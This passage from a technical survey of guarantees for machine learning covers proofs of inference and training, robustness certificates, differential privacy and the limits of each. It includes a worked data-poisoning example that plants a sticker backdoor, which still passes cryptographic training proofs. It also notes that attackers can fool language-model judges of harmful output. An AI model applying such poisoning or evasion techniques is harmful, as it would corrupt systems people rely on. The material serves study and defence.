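The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable. With Sable, producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. Each proof is 135 megabytes and isn't zero-knowledge, so Solberg recommends Sable only for models with public weights. FlashProve hides the weights and its proofs are about 19 megabytes, but by default each proof checks only one token of the reply.

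These systems also depend on different assumptions. Sable relies on hash functions, while zkLLM uses a form of elliptic-curve cryptography, one of the kinds Prince told people to treat as weakened.

*Certified but Private* (2026) shows how the owner of a secret network can also prove that linear bounds certify the robustness of its predictions. For a tiny network that classifies handwritten digits, the proof took 45 seconds and the underlying calculation took about a hundredth of a second.

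Training is much harder to prove because each of its many steps depends on the one before. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for the image network VGG-11. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps, the number VaultGemma took, would require almost three years. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reduces the work by training only a small set of added parameters. Each step then takes about 17 seconds to prove, so 10,000 steps take almost two days. A laptop can check the final proof in 0.2 seconds.

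In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then picks test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them, without proving how it was trained. This order prevents the developer from tuning the model to the questions, but a backdoored model would still pass. The proof took 131 seconds for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model.

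### A valid proof for a poisoned model

Suppose a publisher collects 100 pictures from the web, each described by two numbers. The first, $x_1$, is 1 if the picture shows a stop sign and −1 if it shows a "go" sign. The second, $x_2$, is 4 if there is a bright sticker on the sign and 0 otherwise. Of these pictures, 45 are ordinary "stop" pictures and 45 are ordinary "go" pictures. An attacker planted the other ten, which show stop signs with stickers but are labelled "go". The publisher doesn't notice and digitally signs the collection.

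A developer checks the signature and trains a linear classifier with score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where a positive score means "stop". Both weights start at 0, and he takes one gradient step of size 2 on the average logistic loss. With $y = 1$ for "stop" and $y = -1$ for "go", the new weights are the averages of $y\,x_1$ and $y\,x_2$ over the 100 pictures:

$$w_1 = \frac{45 + 45 - 10}{100} = 0.8, \qquad w_2 = \frac{-10 \times 4}{100} = -0.4.$$

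The classifier gives ordinary stop signs a score of 0.8 and ordinary "go" signs a score of −0.8, so it gets all of them right. A stop sign with a sticker scores $0.8 - 1.6 = -0.8$, so the classifier outputs "go". More training wouldn't help, because the classifier already fits all 100 labels, including the ten false ones.

The developer publishes a proof of training, and the company that runs the classifier attaches a proof to every output. When the classifier outputs "go" for a stop sign with a sticker on it, the driver can verify that the training data is exactly what the publisher signed, that the agreed training procedure produced these weights from that data, and that these weights output "go" for this picture. The proofs don't show that "go" is the correct output, so a driver who relies on them still goes through the stop sign.

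The proof of training also makes the model harder to repair. If the developer quietly removed the ten planted pictures, the weights would be 1 and 0 and the sticker would have no effect, but he could no longer prove that these weights came from the signed collection. He would have to make the removal part of the agreed training procedure, which again requires a way to recognise the poison.

### When nobody can inspect the data

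Defences that look for poison usually need access to individual records or gradients, which cryptographic protocols hide. In the earlier example of federated learning, five honest participants send gradients between 0.7 and 1.4, and two hostile ones send 50. If the server learns only the sum, 105.1, it can't use Krum or any other rule that compares individual gradients.

As a partial remedy, each participant can prove in zero knowledge that their gradient lies within agreed bounds. To prove that a hidden number lies between 0 and 255, for example, a participant commits to the number's eight binary digits, then proves that each digit $b$ satisfies $b(b-1) = 0$, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits together make up the number.

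If the bounds are −2 and 2, the server rejects the two gradients of 50. The hostile participants can still send −2 each. The average across all seven participants is then 0.16, compared with 1.02 for the honest participants alone, so training continues in the right direction at about a sixth of the speed. Bounds offer less protection against a backdoor, because the gradients that plant one can be ordinary in size.

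Another option is to run the inspection on the hidden data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to the training data and the weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can later request any calculation on the hidden data, such as the number of outliers, and get a correct result. However, poison that looks ordinary still passes the test, as it would on open data, and the auditor can't examine suspicious records directly.

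Poisoning can also defeat the secrecy these protocols are meant to provide. Tramèr and colleagues showed in *Truth Serum* that an attacker who controls less than 0.1% of the training data can extract information about other people's records ten to a hundred times more effectively. For example, to find out whether a patient's record is in the training data, the attacker can add several copies of it with a false diagnosis. The model will then repeat the false diagnosis confidently if the real record is absent, but noticeably less confidently if it is present, because the true diagnosis counteracts the false ones.

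Multi-party computation can't prevent this leak, because the information escapes through the finished model, which the protocol is supposed to deliver. Tramèr and colleagues therefore question how much the protocol's privacy guarantee is worth when participants can choose their data freely. Differential privacy does limit the leak, even if an attacker has poisoned the data.

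## Comparing the guarantees: what must be specified in advance

The table compares the typical form of each kind of guarantee.

| Guarantee | Property protected | What the attacker may do | Inputs covered | Main assumptions | Under combination | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input certificate | The model's answer stays the same | Alter the input within a fixed limit | One per certificate | Nobody has tampered with the model | Chances of error add up; poisoning needs a joint proof | Lower accuracy; with smoothing, thousands of runs per input |
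| Poisoning certificate | The model's answer stays the same | Add or delete a fixed number of training records | One per certificate | The training procedure and any shared starting model are sound | Altered inputs need a joint proof | Many models, each with little data |
| Robust estimation | An estimate stays close to the true value | Replace a fixed fraction of the data | None individually, only the estimate as a whole | Honest data follow a known type of distribution | Errors of separate estimates add up | More data; slow filtering for large networks |
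| Differential privacy | No record has much influence on the result | Know all other records and change one | Every data set | Noise and sampling work as specified | Privacy losses add up | Lower accuracy; very large batches |
| Cryptographic protocol | Nobody can break a stated rule, for example by forging a signature | Anything that feasible computation allows | Every message or computation | A certain problem is hard, keys stay secret, the software is correct | Chances of failure add up but stay negligible | Little for signatures; 41 to 50 times the model's running time to prove a language model's replies with Sable |

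Engineers can build large systems from differentially private or cryptographic parts because they know how the parts' guarantees combine. *Pinky Promise or Ironclad* (Szyller, 2026) puts this composability first among the properties that strong guarantees for machine learning should have. Aalto University's *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026) warns that combining defences to address several risks at once can cause unintended interactions.

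The guarantees of differential privacy and cryptography also hold for every data set or message, while a certificate holds for only one input. One explanation is that integrity is much harder to define.

### The argument from specification

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, observes that privacy has both an intuitive requirement and a formal one, whereas integrity has only an intuitive one. A system should solve the task it was designed for and do nothing else, but nobody knows how to write this down without ambiguity. Cryptography, he adds, made much of its progress after researchers had formally defined the attacker's abilities and goals. His observation can be extended into an argument about why integrity guarantees are narrow:

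1. Privacy and protocol security can be defined without knowing the right answer to any question about the world.
2. The integrity of predictions depends on the right answer for every input.
3. Developers use machine learning for tasks where nobody can write those answers down.
4. A proof therefore needs a substitute for correctness, and the usual one is stability under a chosen set of changes.

To see what the substitution costs, let $O(x)$ be the true label of an input $x$, and let $B(x)$ be its perturbation set. A certificate proves that $f(x') = f(x)$ for every $x'$ in $B(x)$. For all those answers to be correct, two more conditions must hold:

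$$f(x) = O(x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad O(x') = O(x)\ \text{ for every } x' \in B(x).$$

A developer can estimate how often the first condition holds by using labelled test pictures. But the condition can still fail on any new picture, which is why Cullen and colleagues object to certificates. The second condition concerns what the altered pictures show, so no analysis of the network can establish it.

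The first premise is well supported. In the forging game, the referee needs only a list of the messages he signed to decide who won. Differential privacy compares two runs of the same algorithm, regardless of whether either result is right, so an algorithm that outputs random numbers is perfectly private. A proof of computation does involve a right answer, but that answer is whatever the program outputs, even if the program is a poisoned model. Szyller describes a similar limit of secure hardware, which produces bad outputs from bad inputs and still attests to them.

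Signatures also don't require anyone to specify which changes are harmless. If someone saves a signed photograph in another format, the signature no longer matches, even though the picture looks the same, but the owner can sign the new file. A classifier has to treat the new file like the original and still detect a change that turns one road sign into another.

### Why nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like

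Suppose a car maker wants to prove that its software detects all pedestrians. In *CAMUS*, Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) explain that a formal version of this property would have to describe every possible image containing a pedestrian, in any weather and from any angle. Checking the property on a given image would also require knowing where the pedestrians are, and a flawless method for finding them would already solve the detection problem.

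Breaking the concept of a person into parts doesn't make it easier to specify. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that legs, arms, a torso and a head are just as hard to specify. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) counts the lack of an explicit specification as an advantage of neural networks, because it makes them suitable for such tasks.

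Girard-Satabin and colleagues propose using a simulator as a substitute. The simulator receives a description $s$ of a scene, including the position of each pedestrian, and draws the image $g(s)$. The correct answer is known by construction, so a verifier can try to prove that the network's output fits $s$ for every scene the simulator can draw. They demonstrated this on a toy driving problem. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a neural network instead of a simulator to generate the images. Either way, the proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it does not cover pedestrians carrying umbrellas if the generator cannot draw them.

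### Harmless changes outside the limit

A good perturbation set would contain every change that leaves the true answer the same, and no others. Distance is a poor approximation to this. For example, adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, while a careful paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning.

Many harmlessly changed images also lie far from the original. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, mention small rotations, stickers and fake eyeglasses, some of which are difficult to describe mathematically. They tested whether resistance to one type of change carries over to others by adversarially training networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and evaluating them against 32 attacks of five types. One type, elastic deformation, shifts the pixels as if the picture were printed on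 rubber and stretched. Training against strong elastic deformations generally improved accuracy under those deformations but lowered it under all four other types of attack.

Certificates transfer poorly too. In *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*, Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured certified accuracy for several limits. The last column counts only images certified for both limits shown and for a third, on the sum of all the changes.

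| Trained for | Clean accuracy | Certified, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Certified, $\ell_2$ 0.5 | Certified, all three limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 51.8% | 36.3% | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| $\ell_2$ only | 78.6% | 0.0% | 56.5% | 0.0% |
| Several limits (fine-tuned) | 40.2% | 30.2% | 30.8% | 29.3% |

The two limits allow very different changes. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 lets an attacker change one of the picture's 3,072 numbers by 0.5, about 16 times as much as the $\ell_\infty$ limit permits. Changing every number by 8/255 would exceed the $\ell_2$ limit more than threefold. A certificate for one distance implies a certificate for the other, but a much smaller one. An $\ell_2$ certificate of 0.5 covers $\ell_\infty$ changes up to $0.5/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.3/255. An $\ell_\infty$ certificate of 8/255 covers $\ell_2$ changes only up to 0.031.

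Neither single-limit network had any certified accuracy against an attacker who can repaint a two-by-two-pixel patch, and the best multi-limit network reached 16.0%. On handwritten digits, however, the network trained for $\ell_\infty$ kept 68.9% certified accuracy against such patches.

A network with a certified accuracy of 0% may still resist some attacks. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) describes networks trained for $\ell_\infty$ certificates whose best proven upper bound on the error rate under $\ell_2$ changes was above 99%, although attacks found errors on only a small share of the images.

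### Changes inside the limit that alter the answer

The opposite problem arises when the permitted changes include some that alter the true label. A classifier that was right before such a change becomes wrong by keeping its answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls this excessive invariance and demonstrates it on a certified model.

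The model classified handwritten digits, and its developers had proved that it was at least 87% accurate when each pixel's brightness could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. That limit allows a white stroke to be darkened to 0.6 and a black background to be lightened to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tried to turn digits into other digits within that limit. Their program altered 100 test digits, using the closest examples of other digits as a guide, and one researcher altered another 50 by hand in an image editor. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits.

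At least 70% of the judges agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's pictures and 88% of the handmade ones. The certified model usually kept its old answer, as the proof required. It matched the original label on 96% of the program's pictures but the human label on only 63%. It agreed with the human judges on 12% of the handmade pictures.

The proof is mathematically correct, but 87% is not the model's accuracy on the pictures that the threat model permits. If the 50 handmade examples are typical, 88% of digits can be changed into another digit within the limit. At least 75% of digits must then be both changeable in this way and among the certified 87%. For each of these, the certificate guarantees that the model will misclassify some permitted picture.

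A limit of 0.4 is extreme, and researchers can certify such large changes only for very simple pictures. At 0.3, the program changed the label people gave to 21% of digits. Lowering the limit doesn't remove the whole problem, because models trained to withstand changes of 0.2 were more likely than an undefended model to miss label changes of 0.3 or more. Jacobsen (2019) had already reported in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* that training for robustness increased this weakness. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) shows that undefended networks have it too, since almost any image's content can be changed without affecting the network's internal activity.

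Such a model can do well on an ordinary test because, as Tramèr and colleagues found, the digit collection contains features that predict the label and survive large changes but have little to do with how people read digits. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue to whether a digit is an 8. The collection contains only neat, centred digits, so a model can rely on such clues without losing accuracy on a test set drawn from it. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the models agree with people more often, though still less often than an undefended model did.

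Natural photographs have the same problem. In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the picture by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is invisible. A classifier that ignores all changes of this size would fail to detect the pineapple, and one that reacts to all of them would misclassify the noisy picture. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues found attacked pictures that no longer fitted their labels even when changes were limited to 8/255.

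Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of distance is as hard as the original classification task. Suppose a measure always places a picture closer to every picture with the same label than to any picture with a different one. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to build a perfect classifier, which would give each new picture the label of the nearest example. The proof doesn't rule out a cautious limit that contains only harmless changes but misses many other harmless ones, and the smallest limits in use are meant to be of this kind.

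### Tasks with a complete specification

The third premise, that nobody can write down the right answers, is false for some tasks. For example, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding receives a handful of numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and outputs one of a few instructions, such as "strong left". Engineers calculated the best instruction for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table, which serves as the specification.

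The table was too large for the onboard computers. According to *Reluplex* (2017), an early version took up more than 2 gigabytes, and 45 small neural networks could replace it using less than 3 megabytes. The networks do not reproduce the table perfectly, but checking every entry reveals the errors. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for simplified public versions of the system, storing the correct instruction wherever a network was wrong. The system then runs the network only when it finds no stored correction. In the best designs, the networks were right at least 97% of the time, and the combined system always matched the table. For turning manoeuvres, it needed almost a thousand times less space than the table.

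This guarantee is about correctness and needs no perturbation set. But it holds only for the situations listed in the table, and a real aircraft is usually between two of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, describe how to address this by rounding the system's inputs to fixed values before running the network. The system then behaves like a large table, and a computer can check every case.

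Giving the specified instruction at each moment still doesn't guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran studied what happens when an aircraft follows the networks' instructions second by second, assuming perfect sensors, immediate obedience and another aircraft flying in a straight line. Working backwards from near-collisions, they usually found a route to one in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the way of a faster one behind it, and the network's instructions turned it back into danger. Random simulation would rarely have revealed such cases. On average, 17 in 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude ended in a near-collision. When they restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe.

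Even a formal rule precise enough for a proof can be mistaken, so it has to be tested against its purpose. One of the ten properties that *Reluplex* checked required that "clear of conflict" never be the network's lowest-rated option when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Thirty-five networks broke this rule, but their behaviour was later judged acceptable because they strongly favour repeating their previous instruction.

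### Rules that cover part of a task

Developers can also prove useful properties without specifying every answer. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, trained classifiers to obey rules for all possible inputs. One such rule is monotonicity. If $F$ is the suspicion score and two inputs differ only in feature $j$, then

$$x_j \le x'_j \;\Rightarrow\; F(x) \le F(x').$$

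Chen and colleagues give the example of a classifier that detects websites that secretly use visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency. Such sites often run several background tasks at once, so, other things being equal, a site with more background tasks should never get a lower suspicion score. A draft classifier breaks this rule by scoring a site with three tasks below a site with one. A verifier finds this pair, training continues with the added requirement that the pair be ordered correctly, and the verifier searches again. The process ends when the verifier proves that no pair breaks the rule.

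Another rule concerns features that an attacker can change with almost no effort, such as the name of a function. If the classifier is at least 98% confident that something is malicious, no change to those features may make it classify that thing as harmless. The perturbation set is therefore defined by what attackers can easily change, and it includes changes of any size to those features. A classifier of spam accounts on Twitter obeyed five rules at once, but its detection rate was 5.4% lower and its false-alarm rate 0.1% higher.

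These rules do not define spam, and even a classifier that calls every account harmless is monotonic, so accuracy still has to come from the data. But the rules show that the second premise is too strong as stated. Full integrity requires specifying every right answer, while a guarantee against a known form of evasion may require only a rule that experts agree on.

Some limits on input changes also have a physical basis. For example, a camera mount may allow a rotation of a few degrees, and a verifier can check that range directly. The network that Jiang, Cheung and Singh trained for $\ell_\infty$ robustness had a certified accuracy of 27.8% for rotations of up to 10 degrees in either direction.

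For poisoning certificates, the condition $O(x') = O(x)$ holds automatically, because corrupting the training data cannot change what a test picture shows. A related difficulty remains, because some new data ought to change the model's answer. If a prediction is certified against 13 added records, then 13 genuine records correcting an old mistake cannot change it either.

For language models, there is often no specification. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, argue that these models have no single well-defined task and that "harmful" output has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether output is harmful, but an attacker can fool that model too. The attacker's changes also have no natural limit, because a model should never produce harmful output, whatever the prompt. Rules about actions, such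 as CaMeL's policies on who may receive a file, are easier to state because they require no judgement of meaning.

### Units and models in privacy and cryptography

As VaultGemma's repeated sequences showed, differential privacy gives much weaker protection to information that appears in several records. Rando and colleagues note that language models' training data has no clear boundaries between data points. Alice's address, for example, might appear in her own record and in letters from five friends. A developer could treat everything about Alice as one record, but would then have to recognise every passage that refers to her. That requires judging meaning, which is the same obstacle that integrity guarantees face.

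Cryptographic proofs depend on a model of what the attacker can observe. A proof about signatures may assume that the attacker sees only messages and signatures, but a real one might learn the key by measuring how long a device takes to sign. Szyller points out that cryptography relies on test programmes, audits and checks for such leaks, even though its mathematics is sound.

In both fields, designers can often make the system fit the definition. A company can count all the data in a user's account as one record, and an engineer can build a device that always takes the same time to sign a message. The designers of a road-sign classifier would have to define which pictures still show a stop sign, and they cannot simply choose which ones do.

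## Why stronger guarantees cost accuracy, data and computation

Even if engineers specified exactly which changes to a road sign are harmless, they might have no practical way to build a classifier that withstands all of them. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known learning methods produce vulnerable classifiers: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right method. Theorists have constructed tasks in which accuracy, data or computation is the obstacle, but real images may not resemble those tasks.

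### When accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task that no classifier can solve both accurately and robustly. Each input belongs to the class "stop" ($y = 1$) or "go" ($y = -1$). It has one strong feature, which equals $y$ in 95% of cases and $-y$ in the rest, and $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

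With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature indicates the right class only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it indicates the right class 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the average almost always wrong. The same attack barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only this feature has an accuracy of 95% with or without an attack.

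No classifier can combine the two advantages. If the strong feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier has clean accuracy $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$, a clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and a clean accuracy of 96% limits it to 76%.

An input whose strong feature indicates "go" and whose weak features indicate "stop" may be a genuine "stop" input, because the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time. An attacker can make the 95% of "go" inputs with a correct strong feature look exactly the same. A classifier has to treat both groups alike, and the attacked group is 19 times as large. If its clean accuracy is 99%, it misclassifies at most a fifth of the genuine "stop" inputs that look like this, so it classifies at most a fifth of the attacked inputs correctly, however much training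 data it has.

The conflict arises because the attacker can turn a "go" input into one indistinguishable from a genuine "stop" input. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) argues that this is not true of pictures. It calls data $r$-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. A classifier that gives each input the class of the nearest genuine example is then perfect, because an input changed by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other.

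The table shows the smallest $\ell_\infty$ distance measured between images from different classes in each of four datasets, in brightness levels out of 255. Restricted ImageNet contains only some of ImageNet's classes.

| Collection | Usual attack limit | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
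| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

All the distances between pictures from different classes are more than twice the attack limit. On CIFAR-10, any two training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 levels in at least one pixel value, while the attacker may change each value by only 8. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet exclude a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy pictures.

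Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples, so closer pairs may exist among all possible pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues' human judges found that some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer showed the labelled object, so the separation is probably not perfect. The measured separation is still good evidence that the conflict in the constructed task explains only a small part of the accuracy that robust image classifiers lose.

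A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a family of tasks where this happens. Suppose each input has 50 features that are each 1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always gives the label. A learner can reach 100% accuracy with the tiny feature alone. The 50 large features also determine the label, but only through an arbitrary table with $2^{50}$ entries. A classifier with this table would be perfectly robust to small changes. Once an attacker erases the tiny feature, the learner needs the table, but a million training examples reveal only about a billionth of it.

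Real networks show a milder version of this gap. Yang and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 that withstood attacks on 93% of its training pictures but only 44% of the test pictures, so it could learn to resist attacks but generalised poorly to new pictures. Adding dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, raised the robust accuracy of their best TRADES network from 48.6% to 52.3%.

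### Why robustness takes more data

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning. In its main model, an input of class $y$ is the vector $y\theta$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ coordinates. The learner must estimate $\theta$ from labelled examples.

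Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, every entry of $\theta$ is 1 or −1, and $\sigma = 5$. A single example is mostly noise, yet a linear classifier that uses its entries, multiplied by its label, as weights is over 99% accurate because the errors in the 10,000 weights largely cancel out. An attacker who can change each coordinate by 0.5 can stop the errors from cancelling by moving every coordinate, including those with wrong weights, in the direction that lowers the classifier's score for the correct label. The classifier then misclassifies nearly everything. If the weights are instead the average of 16 such examples, each multiplied by its label, the classifier is over 99% accurate even under this attack.

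In general, if $\sigma$ is a suitable multiple of $d^{1/4}$, one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number $n$ needed for robustness to changes of $\epsilon$ per coordinate satisfies

$$\frac{c\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

for constants $c$ and $c'$, provided $\epsilon$ is neither too small nor above a quarter. Quadrupling the number of coordinates therefore roughly doubles the data requirement. Below the lower limit, no learning method does noticeably better than always giving the same answer.

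The need for extra data depends on the type of data, however. In another model from the same paper, every coordinate is 1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1 needs no extra data, because rounding removes any small change. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why researchers made early progress on them.

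The extra examples don't need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, train an ordinary classifier on the few labelled examples, use it to label many others, and then train a robust classifier on everything. In Schmidt and colleagues' main model, this reaches high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary learning needs. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, explain the effect by splitting the robust error into two parts. If $B(x)$ is the perturbation set of $x$, then

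$$\Pr[\exists x' \in B(x): f(x') \ne y] \;\le\; \Pr[f(x) \ne y] + \Pr[\exists x' \in B(x): f(x') \ne f(x)].$$

Only the first term on the right involves the true label $y$. The other measures whether the prediction is stable, and a developer can check and improve stability on unlabelled pictures. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) proved that unlabelled data can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, even if nothing is known about the distribution of the data. The learner needs about as many unlabelled examples as a fully supervised method would need labelled ones.

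This fits results on CIFAR-10, where training on generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 56.9% to 73.8%. Better use of computation also helps. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the previous best training run had used too large a network for its computation budget, and they matched its robustness with 20% less computation.

More data may not make a robust classifier as accurate as an ordinary one on unaltered inputs. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for simple models, additional data can widen the accuracy gap by helping the ordinary classifier more than the robust one. In some cases the gap starts to shrink once there is enough data, but in others, such as Tsipras and colleagues' task, robustness and accuracy conflict however much data there is.

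### Why smoothing gives such small limits per pixel

Randomised smoothing produces useful $\ell_2$ certificates for large photographs but very weak $\ell_\infty$ certificates, because an $\ell_2$ radius of $R$ covers an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$ in a picture of $d$ numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so the radius of 0.64 in the earlier smoothing example covers a change of about 0.0017 to every number, or 0.4 of a brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. The certificate therefore does not cover an attack that changes every number by one level. For a CIFAR-10 picture, the same $\ell_2$ radius covers about 2.9 levels.

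*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that changing the noise distribution can hardly improve the guarantee if the noise is independent and identically distributed across pixels. A smoothing certificate must hold for every classifier that would produce the same vote shares. One such classifier adds up all the pixel values and compares the total with a threshold. Random noise partly cancels in this sum and changes it by only about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, while an attacker who shifts every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the same direction changes it by $d\epsilon$. The attacker can therefore overturn the vote once $\epsilon$ reaches a small multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt{d}$.

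For symmetric, continuous noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that the certified $\ell_\infty$ radius is at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{2d}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-p_A}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_B}}\right),$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the top two classes. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this limit is about 0.7 of a brightness level for the large photograph. The ordinary normal distribution already achieves 0.4, so other distributions have little room for improvement.

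Adding much more noise isn't a solution. To certify changes of 8/255 on the large photograph with normal noise and the same vote shares, $\sigma$ would have to be about 9.5, almost ten times the full range from black to white. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) proved in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* that this problem affects any noise distribution that has to work for every classifier. The variance of the noise must grow at least in proportion to $d$ for 99% of the pixels.

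Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extended the limit to noise that varies from one input to another. Their theorem has just two conditions: clearly different inputs must remain distinguishable under the noise, and the certificate must use only the vote shares. They note that a method could get around the limit by collecting more information about the classifier, but one existing method that does this was about 100 times slower.

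*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gets more information with less computation by also measuring the votes under a second noise distribution. If the classifier is right on practically all noisy copies whose noise is shorter than a certain length, the method can use a suitable type of noise to certify an $\ell_2$ radius of at least $0.02\sigma\sqrt{d}$ when $d$ is large enough. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ gives an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $0.02\sigma$, which doesn't shrink as pictures get larger. For $\sigma = 0.5$, that is about 2.5 brightness levels. The classifier has to meet the condition on each picture being certified, and Li and colleagues found that a well-trained ImageNet classifier may do so for a significant share of pictures. In their experiments, the method consistently certified larger radii than standard smoothing.

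*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reduces the dimension instead, by projecting the picture onto fewer numbers before adding the noise. The limits apply only to smoothing, not to exact verification, which certified a small network against changes of up to 8/255 on 35% of CIFAR-10 pictures.

### Why checking a network is hard

Exact verification takes too long in the worst case because a neural network can encode a logic puzzle. Consider two switches, $a$ and $b$, that are each on (1) or off (0), with the conditions that at least one must be on and at least one must be off. The expression

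$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$$

is 1 if the first condition holds and 0 if both switches are off. Similarly, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$ is 1 if the other condition holds and 0 if both are on. A network also accepts fractions as inputs, so the designer subtracts the penalty $a - \mathrm{ReLU}(2a-1)$, which is zero only if $a$ is exactly 0 or 1, and does the same for $b$. The total score reaches 2 only if the puzzle has a solution.

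The same construction works for puzzles with thousands of switches and conditions. A certificate that the score always stays below the number of conditions would prove that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, along with every other problem in the class NP. A problem in NP is called NP-complete if a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for all the others, and no such method exists unless P = NP.

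Real networks are rarely this hard to verify. *Reluplex* proved properties of aircraft networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Splitting on every neuron would have produced $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, but the program could ignore many neurons. Developers can also choose a network that is easy to verify, such as one with a known Lipschitz constant. NP-completeness only rules out a fast verifier that works for every network an attacker or a careless developer might supply.

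Convex relaxations are faster, but the tightness of their bounds is limited. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) analysed verifiers that replace each nonlinear function separately with a convex region around its graph. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, they proved that no such verifier can give tighter bounds than the one that uses the smallest possible region for every function, even with a different mathematical formulation.

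The earlier example with two identical neurons shows how this barrier arises. The difference between their outputs is always 0, but straight-line bounds could only place it between −0.05 and 0.05. Even the smallest convex region gives no tighter bounds, because it doesn't capture the fact that the two outputs are always equal. At $x = 0$, it allows one output to be 0.05 and the other 0.

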